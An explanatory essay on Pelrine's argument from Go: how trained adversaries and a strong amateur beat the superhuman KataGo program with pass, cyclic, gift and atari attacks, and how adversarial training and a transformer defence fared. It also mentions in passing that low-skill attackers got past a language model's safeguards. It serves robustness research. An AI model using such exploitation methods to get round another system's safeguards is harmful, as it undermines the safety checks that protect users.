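# Kellin Pelrine's argument from Go that capability does not imply robustness

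## What Pelrine claims, and the background it needs

The argument from Go uses evidence from a board game to make a point about artificial intelligence. A Go program can play better than any human professional and still lose repeatedly to an opponent who knows its weaknesses. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) drew the general conclusion: "Just because a system is capable does not mean it is robust." Kellin Pelrine was one of the five authors of the post, which appeared on the site of FAR.AI, a Californian research organisation that works on AI safety. In 2022 Pelrine, an amateur player, beat KataGo, an open-source program that outplays the best professionals, with a strategy he had learned from a second AI built to defeat KataGo.

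### Pelrine's own words and the joint ones

Pelrine holds a doctorate in AI from McGill University and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to his FAR.AI profile, *Kellin Pelrine*, he now leads the technical work of its Frontier Safety division, which began with red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) and is expanding into broader evaluations and safeguards. He is a 6 dan Go player, one level below the top amateur grade, and an older biography on his website says he has twice represented the United States at international events. Nobody would expect even an amateur that strong to win an ordinary game against KataGo.

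Pelrine's own public statements are narrower than the argument now associated with him, and concern one weakness in one game. Richard Waters, who broke the story in the Financial Times in February 2023, quoted him on how hard the winning strategy is to learn ("not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult") and reported his view that an intermediate player could use it. Pelrine also told Waters that the program failed to notice the danger even when he had almost finished surrounding its stones, although "as a human it would be quite easy to spot." He makes the same observation about the trap in his commentary on one of the AI-played games, on the project's website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The sweeping statements in the Financial Times came from other people. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, objected to companies deploying very large AI systems "with little verification",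 and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines."

Pelrine has also given two long interviews. According to the episode summary for the podcast AI Stories, he explains his 14–1 result and how the team used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find KataGo's weaknesses. The summary then lists a discussion of why "building stronger models isn't always enough" to have an effect in the real world, which belongs to the part of the conversation about his research on misinformation and political polarisation. A stronger model can disappoint there for reasons that involve no opponent, such as unrealistic data, so the phrase is weak evidence for his views on robustness, even though it resembles the argument from Go. The other interview, The Inside View's *Kellin Pelrine on beating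 the strongest go AI*, is the second of a pair, the first of which covers the research paper.

The general thesis therefore comes from joint work. Pelrine is third of five authors on the 2023 post, fourth of six on its sequel, *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), and third of five on *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025). The argument is his in the sense that he signed it and played the games, but not every sentence in those texts should be read as his personal opinion.

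### Go and the programs that play it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point it touches. A group is "alive" if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, and "dead" if its owner can no longer save it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives extra points (komi) for moving second. Human players settle the score by agreeing on which groups are dead, but programs need a mechanical rule. Gleave and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that removes only the stones an algorithm can prove dead and leaves the rest on the board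 for scoring.

Computers played Go poorly for decades because the game has too many possible continuations to check. That changed with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Most strong Go programs are now modeled on its successor, AlphaZero. One of them is KataGo, whose lead developer is David Wu.

A program of this type has a neural network that takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each possible next move, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. The value output estimates who will win. KataGo also estimates the winning margin in points. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains that this made KataGo popular with human players as a study tool.

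The program then checks the network's suggestions with Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play, preferring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy output favours but the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the value output scores it, and the program uses that score to update its estimate for every position along the line. Each pass is one visit. After a fixed number of visits, the program normally plays the most visited move. More visits usually mean stronger play. Gleave and colleagues rate KataGo at the level of a top-100 European professional without any search, and above all humans with 4,096 visits per move.

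The program generates its training data through self-play, playing many games against copies of itself. Training adjusts the policy output to match the moves the search preferred, and the value output to predict the winner. Better outputs make the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better examples for the next round. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, since the opponent is always as good as the learner.

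Self-play trains the network on positions that copies of the program steer into. If neither side ever heads for a certain kind of position, nothing corrects the network's errors about it. The search may miss these errors too, because it uses the same network to evaluate positions, unless it reads far enough ahead to reach the capture itself. Gleave gave Waters a similar explanation for the weakness, that the winning tactic is rare and the programs had seen too few games like it, but the researchers considered the precise cause a matter of conjecture.

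Morse thinks KataGo's advantage over people is its judgment of who stands better in a position, rather than an ability to calculate further ahead, as most people assume. In Morse's view, the best human is about as good as KataGo at reading out sequences, perhaps better. If so, the value estimate that makes KataGo superhuman in ordinary games is also the part that fails here, since, as Gleave and colleagues write, KataGo "systematically misevaluates" large ring-shaped groups.

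### Is KataGo still superhuman?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a three-game match. The result does not show that humans have caught up, because Shin had a two-stone handicap. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Morse values this head start at about 18 points and adds that the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's features for handicap play. In the deciding game Shin had five hours on the clock, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Yonhap news agency coverage.

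Morse estimates that the Chinese program FineArt wins roughly 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap. Shin's victory was an achievement, and it suggests that the gap between the best human and the best programs can be measured in points, but it does not close that gap. Shin won the last game by the usual means, avoiding fights and turning his early lead into territory. Pelrine, a much weaker player, needed no handicap because he was aiming at a specific error.

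### Capability and robustness

Gleave and colleagues describe capability as doing very well in the typical situations a system is trained for, and robustness as avoiding bad outcomes in the worst ones. For a Go program, both ideas fit into simple formulas. Let w(P, Q) be the probability that program P beats opponent Q. Let D be the mix of opponents that P usually meets, and let A be the set of opponents that someone might deliberately send against it. Then:

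Capability: C(P) = the average of w(P, Q) over opponents Q drawn from D

Robustness: R(P) = the lowest value of w(P, Q) for any opponent Q in A

Suppose a program faces 10,000 usual opponents, always beats 9,999 of them, and always loses to the remaining one. Its capability is 0.9999, but if that one opponent is also in A, its robustness is zero. A tester who picks 100 of the opponents at random will miss that opponent 99% of the time, so the tester should expect to see the program win every game.

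The definition is useful only when A is limited to opponents with modest skill, computing power or access to the system. In principle there is a perfect way to play Go, although no human or machine can compute it, and a perfect player would beat every existing program and human champion. If A includes such a player, everyone's robustness is close to zero and the comparison is uninformative.

The attackers' weakness at Go is important to the argument because it shows that they did not beat KataGo by being better at the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the paper behind the post, reports that training the attacking programs took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and that human amateurs beat them easily. One of the amateurs on the project's *Human games* page is Tony Wang, a co-author of the paper and a novice at Go.

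D can also change. Once a trick becomes public and ordinary players start using it, it becomes part of the play the program usually faces, so measured capability falls too. Gleave and colleagues note that many other Go enthusiasts have since beaten strong programs this way.

One can also object to the word "superhuman", as an explainer of the research on the forum LessWrong does in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. If a system is superhuman only when no human can beat it, then KataGo never qualified, and its loss to an amateur is no puzzle. Pelrine himself sometimes puts the word in quotation marks, as in his profile for the funder Schmidt Sciences, *Kellin Pelrine*. But people called these programs superhuman because of their results against top players, which is a statement about C(P). Changing the definition doesn't answer the practical question of whether such results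 allow anyone to conclude something about R(P).

### Three claims of different strength

The sentence about capable systems not being robust can support at least three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The existence claim is that at least one superhuman system has a flaw that a much weaker opponent can exploit. One clear case is enough to refute the general rule that high capability guarantees high robustness, so the claim does not depend on how unusual KataGo is or whether Wu fixes the flaw next year. A system's robustness is no higher than its chance of beating any single opponent in A. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one KataGo-based bot, so the bot won about 7 percent. Fifteen games are a small sample, and the bot's true chance against him could be as high as roughly 30 percent. If players like him belong in A, the bot's robustness is no higher than that chance,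 and even 30 percent is very low for a program of its strength against an amateur.

The persistence claim is that such flaws survive ordinary repairs, like training the program on examples of the attack. Pelrine's wins are not evidence for this, since a flaw can be serious and still easy to fix. One successful opponent is enough to show that robustness is low, but showing that it is high requires ruling out every opponent in A, including those nobody has thought of. Tseng and colleagues reported in *Beyond the Board* that retrained programs withstood the original attack and then lost to new ones. Such results can show that particular repairs failed but not that every repair will fail, so the persistence claim is more credible if it means that repair is difficult than if it means that repair is impossible.

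The generality claim is that we should expect the same of other advanced AI systems. This claim goes furthest beyond the evidence, and Gleave and colleagues state it more carefully in some places than in others. They write that greater capability does not "necessarily" remove such weaknesses, and a single exception is enough to show that. They also write that robustness "is lagging behind" capability, which describes a trend across AI and needs evidence from many systems. When they ask who can say that future AI won't have similar vulnerabilities, they place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it won't. That is sensible when deciding whether to trust a system with something important, but it is not evidence that the vulnerabilities will exist.

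Evidence from Go could understate or overstate how hard robustness is to achieve in other fields. Go has fixed rules, an unambiguous winner and unlimited practice games that are easy to generate, all of which should make a robust program easier to build than in messier fields. Tseng and colleagues rely on this in their 2025 paper when they conclude that robustness is hard "even for superhuman systems in narrow domains like Go." But the attackers could also practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, which the operator of an online service can at least try to prevent. The Go programs also share a design, so several of them failing in the same way is weaker evidence than several independent failures would be.

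Direct tests on other kinds of AI avoid this problem because they provide evidence on the generality claim without relying on an analogy to a board game. Much of the work now listed on Pelrine's FAR.AI profile is of this kind, including a May 2026 evaluation in which low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. KataGo is such a clean counterexample to the idea that capability implies robustness because Go has a clear benchmark for superhuman performance, which tests on other kinds of AI usually lack.

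## How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

The search for a flaw in KataGo began with a board position that Michael Dennis, one of Pelrine's co-authors, built by hand. Black can always win from this position by connecting two of its groups whenever White tries to separate them. KataGo, playing both sides, still lost as Black 40 percent of the time. Adam Gleave told Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath* (2023), that this position convinced the team KataGo had "major blindspots", and that finding an attack afterwards "wasn't that hard." But KataGo might never let an opponent reach such a position in a real game, so the team needed an opponent that could steer it into trouble from an empty board.

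### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* assumes limited access to KataGo. The attacker can feed KataGo's network any position and see the output, as anyone running a copy of the program can, but cannot read the numbers inside the network. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass. KataGo's network does not change throughout the attack, so it cannot learn from its losses.

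The team trained the adversary with most of KataGo's method, but had it play against KataGo instead of copies of itself. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search had to change too. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy output, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. Against KataGo those predictions would be wrong, so on KataGo's turns the adversary's search picks a move from KataGo's policy output instead. If a move threatens a large group but KataGo's policy output strongly favours playing elsewhere, an ordinary search would predict a good defence and reject the move. The adversary's search follows the line in which KataGo ignores the threat, and finds the resulting capture.

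This method leaves out KataGo's search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. The team also tried simulating the search in full, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo gets, and most experiments use the method without search.

The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The team therefore began with an early, weak snapshot of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest snapshot playing without search, the team increased KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 visits per move.

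Training the final adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 14.0 percent of the compute the team estimates was used to train KataGo. An earlier snapshot from the same run, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's compute, already won 94 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The post by Gleave and colleagues gives figures for both snapshots.

### The pass attack

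The first adversary took far less training, about 0.13 percent as much as KataGo, and exploited the way a game of Go ends. It secured one corner, left KataGo the rest of the board, scattered a few weak stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game.

Under the computer rules the team used, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. KataGo had left the adversary's weak stones uncaptured, so KataGo's huge area counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its small corner. It won 99.9 percent of its games this way against KataGo without search.

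The MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) recounts that some Go players dismissed the first draft of the paper as relying on quirks of one ruleset. Two humans would have agreed that the weak stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily.

Gleave and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these rules, among others, and that they had set it to play by them. They had also switched off the optional features that make it pass in a friendlier, more human way. They added that, from a machine-learning standpoint, KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play, so its safety under human rules was "largely a lucky coincidence."

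The reply is right that KataGo made a mistake under its own rules. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points after its final move, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86. But the pass attack still does little to support the existence claim, because it worked only on weak versions of KataGo and never beat a superhuman one. The adversary won 87.8 percent of games against 8 visits per move when it simulated KataGo's search in full, and 8 percent against 16 visits. The team estimates that KataGo would rank within the world's top 500 players with 8 visits and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits.

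The pass attack was easy to block. The team added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves outside its secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When the team trained a new adversary against the patched program, it found the cyclic attack.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

Pelrine's commentary in FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

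The adversary opened badly. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board, which players would normally consider dead. KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary used those stones to help build a second, outer ring around KataGo's surrounding stones. By then KataGo's stones formed a loop, with the adversary's stones both inside and outside.

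The adversary took more than a hundred moves to close the outer ring, and KataGo could have saved the loop at almost any time. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo's last chance to save the loop passed at move 189, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In a second game, played at 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91 percent at move 248 and less than 1 percent at move 250. It rose above 99 percent at move 254, fell below 1 percent at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268 and was below 1 percent again at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the loop. In most games the estimate stays above 99 percent for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

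David Wu set out a theory of the cause in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A group's safety depends partly on its liberties, the empty points it touches. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count the liberties of a long group is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route, but in a loop the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties again. The network might count twelve or eighteen liberties for a ring that has six, and so fail to defend it.

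Wu was more than 70 percent confident in the broad outline of this theory. The post's author doubted that it was the whole story, because KataGo handles simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supported the theory, since KataGo fails only when there is a large loop. In many positions that KataGo misjudges, breaking the loop and leaving the rest of the fight the same removes the error, which also supports the theory. Further evidence comes from board size, since the adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it manages to set up a loop. Wu guesses that large, vulnerable loops occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so self-play put little pressure on the network to learn a better way of counting.

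### More search helps, but not enough

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches. "Patched" means that KataGo had the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
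| 10,000,000 | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched results matter because the patch itself has a weakness. It sometimes forces KataGo to play a losing move when passing would be correct, and a different adversary learned to exploit that. The cyclic attack works at least as well without the patch, so the patch did not create the flaw that the cyclic attack exploits.

The figure for 10 million visits comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 percent. Even 58 percent would be remarkable, because KataGo was examining more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as its opponent. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

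Pelrine studied why more search doesn't protect KataGo from this attack. He took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. More search helped, but those games came from an adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary, which had faced much deeper search, set traps that KataGo had to read further ahead to detect. In samples of 25 wins by each adversary, the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The team then gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

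### Other programs, and Pelrine's own games

The team also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it repeatedly mispredicted what both opponents would play.

These rates are low, but a beginner playing normally would expect to win none of those games. Tony Wang pointed out on LessWrong that someone who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5 percent of the time would have a rating within the top 250, whereas this adversary loses to Wang, a novice. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with loops and found that all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. The win rates were probably low more because the adversary was closely fitted to KataGo than because the other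 programs could resist the attack.

Pelrine's results support that reading, because a person can adapt. He learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. This was a far better rate than the adversary's, although the adversary faced up to 40,000 visits. He also beat Leela Zero and a new KataGo network with 100,000 visits each. The page shows one such game against each program, which is enough to prove that a human can win at that setting but too few to show how often.

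Pelrine's longest series was 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. In the one game he lost, he still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The attacker has to keep the score on the rest of the board close enough for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine also won games in which he gave the bot three, five and nine free stones at the start. A professional given nine stones would almost never lose to any human or machine.

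One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the real winner was a computer, since finding the strategy took a large training run. The post's author compared this to a chess player using a computer to prepare for Magnus Carlsen and then playing the winning line at the board. Both can be right without affecting the claim that such a flaw exists. The computation required limits who can discover the flaw, but a good amateur can use it once someone has published it.

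DeepMind researchers had meanwhile used a similar method to attack a copy of AlphaZero, winning 65 percent of games against it at 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues call the two results together "strong evidence" that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. The results are suggestive, but KataGo is the clearer case because the AlphaZero copy may not have been superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* places the copy's strength somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above that of the best human.

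### Why one rating cannot describe all the players

Go players, like chess players, often compare strength with Elo ratings. If player A is rated d points above player B, the formula for A's expected share of wins is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Turned round, it gives the rating gap implied by a result:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol imply a rating gap of about 240 points. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against the bot imply a gap of about 458 points (400 × log₁₀(14)), though with so few games the uncertainty is large, from roughly 130 points to more than 1,000. If the bot was only as good as the top-ranked human of the time, who was rated 3,845, Pelrine's rating would be about 4,303, which nobody believes reflects his Go ability because it is far above that of every human professional.

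The adversary won 1,007 games and lost 45 against KataGo with 4,096 visits. That record would put it about 540 Elo points above a program that is far stronger than any human. Yet when the team let the public play the adversary on KGS for a month, it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank, over more than 2,300 games. Wang beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo would beat Wang, and Wang beats the adversary. No set of ratings can predict all three results, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above Wang, and Wang above the adversary. Playing more games to estimate the ratings would not fix this. A rating summarises how a player does against its usual opponents, and it predicts a new match well only if that player has no special weakness against the new opponent.

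The team looked for such a circle from the start, as a sign that the adversary was exploiting a flaw rather than playing better Go. Some theorists had expected circles like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, to become rare among highly skilled players in games like Go. The adversary was not highly skilled, which may be why it didn't fit this pattern.

### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

Gleave told Scientific American, for *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), that he had "wrestled with" this question and that the team now says "typically superhuman." Wu said strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases." Both accept the distinction between average and worst-case performance made in the argument Pelrine signed. Wu's wording is clearer, because "typically" might suggest that failures happen by chance, whereas an opponent who knows the attack can try to cause one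 in every game.

Oddly, under the stricter definition in the LessWrong post, KataGo could stop being superhuman because people had learned a trick, without any change in the program. Pelrine's argument works only if KataGo is superhuman in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, its defeat would show only that a weak program can lose.

Marcus and Stuart Russell make a claim about why the program lost. Marcus writes that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on massive data "without true depth", and he takes Pelrine's victory as a reminder that deep learning may fail in new circumstances. Russell similarly told Waters, for *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature* (2023), that such systems "understand" only the kinds of situations they have already encountered.

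Wu's theory gives some support to the view that KataGo doesn't understand Go. If he is right, KataGo never learned what a liberty is in the way a beginner does, only a method of counting that works in nearly every game. But understanding is hard to test, and KataGo plays well in many positions it has never seen. The failure also isn't inherent to neural networks. In the pass-attack games, the adversary's network predicted the final score almost perfectly. It is much smaller than KataGo's but had trained on such games. This suggests that KataGo's failure reflects a gap in its training at least as much as a shallow understanding. Pelrine's claim doesn't depend on whether KataGo understands Go, since KataGo loses these games either way.

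## Whether the weakness can be trained away

If KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because large loops were rare in self-play, training it on such loops might fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, each time training new adversaries against the repaired program. Pelrine was one of three joint advisers on the project, and he also analysed the games and tried the new attacks by hand.

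### Why Go should favour the defender

The team expected robustness to be easier to achieve in Go than in most fields. The best programs are far ahead of human players, and an attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass. Go is also adversarial, so a program already trains against an opponent trying to beat it. In theory, it can learn to resist attacks without getting worse at ordinary play. The defenders also knew which attack to expect, and people can easily teach a novice to stop it.

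The team set two main goals. The program should not make game-losing mistakes that a human could easily correct, and it should not lose reliably to an adversary that is cheap to train. With w(P, Q) again as P's chance of beating Q, the second goal can be written as:

T(P, p) = the least computing power needed to train an adversary Q for which w(P, Q) ≤ p

The adversary may use no more computing power per move than P does. A copy of P would win half its games against P, so T(P, 0.5) can't exceed the compute needed to train P. A successful attack sets an upper limit on T, but a failed one proves much less because a better attack, or one that needs less compute, may exist.

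### Training on hand-picked positions

In December 2022, David Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of loop. After this training, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

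The team then continued training an existing cyclic adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network. The new version won 65 percent of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move and 27 percent when it had 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3 percent.

The repaired network was also vulnerable. The team fine-tuned another adversary against this May 2024 network, and it won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. The adversary builds a larger, more oblong ring. Fine-tuning it took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 chip, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

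KataGo received only light adversarial training, because Wu also had to protect its strength in ordinary games. The failure of that training is therefore weak evidence that heavier training of the same kind would fail.

### The gift attack

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to needlessly give away two stones.

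The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo adds a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which a rule called superko forbids. Because KataGo cannot recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

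When the team reported the flaw, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The gift attack matters because fixing how KataGo judges loops would not stop it. But its win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and after Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Pelrine tries the new attacks

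Pelrine, again working from game records, reproduced the gift attack against KataGo with a single visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to search the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find what follows, a balance that is hard for a human to control.

The cyclic attack that had won 65 percent of games was also difficult to use. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with it against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring also served another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the capture. KataGo chose the same losing move when given 4,096 visits.

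The attack with the larger ring was easier. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. These games show that a strong amateur can still exploit a repaired KataGo, but they don't give a win rate to compare with his earlier series. The repairs had made at least one of the attacks much harder for him.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The team's own defence used far more adversarial training. It started from the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The team then froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it.

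After nine rounds, the defender usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against when it had at least 16 visits. The team then trained a ninth adversary against it. That adversary won 59 percent of games when the defender had 4,096 visits and 42 percent when it had 65,536.

All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, with differences that a human player would find minor. The second put a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth used a small diamond. A person who knew how to stop one could almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the inside group before the ring is captured. The defender learned to handle the versions it had faced but did not learn this general defense.

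The ninth adversary descended from adversaries trained against every earlier version of the defender, an advantage an outsider would lack. The team therefore trained two more adversaries without access to those versions. One won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The other won 91 percent at 512 and 5 percent at 4,096.

The first of these is called the atari adversary, after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the defender to build a ring containing "bamboo joints", a normally reliable way of connecting stones across a gap. When the adversary threatens to cut a joint, the defender connects it and fills its own last liberty. The adversary then captures the whole ring. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari.

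These results make the defender look fairly safe from outsiders when it searches deeply, but an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against much deeper search. The ninth adversary's results also prove that the defender has a weakness at high visit counts, though the two outside adversaries did not find it.

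The defence made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against the final defender, which the team rated 107 Elo points weaker. The defender was still clearly superhuman.

### Replacing the convolutional network

To test Wu's theory that the convolutional design makes KataGo miscount liberties around a loop, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch in each layer. The team trained the transformer from scratch on games it played against itself, so it could not have learned the flaw by imitating KataGo.

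The transformer was a strong player, though it needed much more search than KataGo. The team estimated it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable. An adversary fine-tuned against it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it with a cyclic attack at the same number of visits, the easiest of his successful replications at high search. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

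In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer's error depended on a loop of stones. At 512 visits, it gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent, although Black was winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was correct.

### Why the press reported 91, 81 and 78 percent

Press coverage of the study gave win rates of 91, 81 and 78 percent. These are accurate figures for one attack on each defence (the gift attack, the atari attack and the attack on the transformer, respectively), but they come from very different amounts of search. The last column of the table gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

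| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final nine-round defender | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
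| Final nine-round defender | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Final nine-round defender | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Final nine-round defender | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's December 2023 network is already superhuman at 512 visits, so the 91 percent figure reported in the press describes a real failure by a superhuman program. But the gift and atari attacks mostly stop working when KataGo searches more, and the three figures in the press leave out the larger-ring attack, which continues to work.

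The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than a victim with 512, so they might have won by searching more. The team tested this by reducing the search of the gift adversary and the two outside adversaries. These three still won between 13 and 29 percent of games with no search, and between 55 and 91 percent with 64 visits.

The attack on the transformer doesn't meet the team's standard for a low-compute attack. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, mostly because it started from the original adversary, which had itself taken a lot of compute to train. The fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

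### How much the repairs achieved

None of the later attacks on a trained defence matched the original adversary's 97 percent win rate at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* also describes defending against any one fixed attack as "quick and easy". Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defender.

Whether new attacks take more compute depends on how much of the adversary's training one counts. The ninth adversary's full training history took 7,337 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But an attacker who already has a good adversary may need only a few hundred more, as the attack on the May 2024 network did. The atari adversary also learned to beat the nine-round defender at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original adversary needed to beat undefended KataGo.

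More search helps the defended programs against the adversaries, but less than it should. For comparison, the team measured how much extra search helped each program against a copy of itself whose search was held fixed. The programs needed more extra search to start beating the strongest adversaries than to start beating their own copies.

These results support the weaker form of the persistence claim. Repairs made KataGo harder to exploit, but new attacks still beat every defence the team tried. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether training on enough different attacks could eventually protect a Go program completely.

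### What might cause the flaw

The transformer result is strong evidence that convolutional networks are not the sole cause, but it does not refute all of Wu's explanation. Convolution may make one faulty way of judging loops easy to learn, and a transformer may learn a different one because loops are just as rare in its training. The team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. In separate work that Tseng and colleagues cite, a hybrid of the two designs did better on cyclic positions than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

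Self-play, which both designs share, is now a more likely cause. The transformer's one loss to a professional fits this explanation. It misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed until Wu added positions from it to the training data. That fix worked, perhaps because one opening is a much narrower problem than all possible loops.

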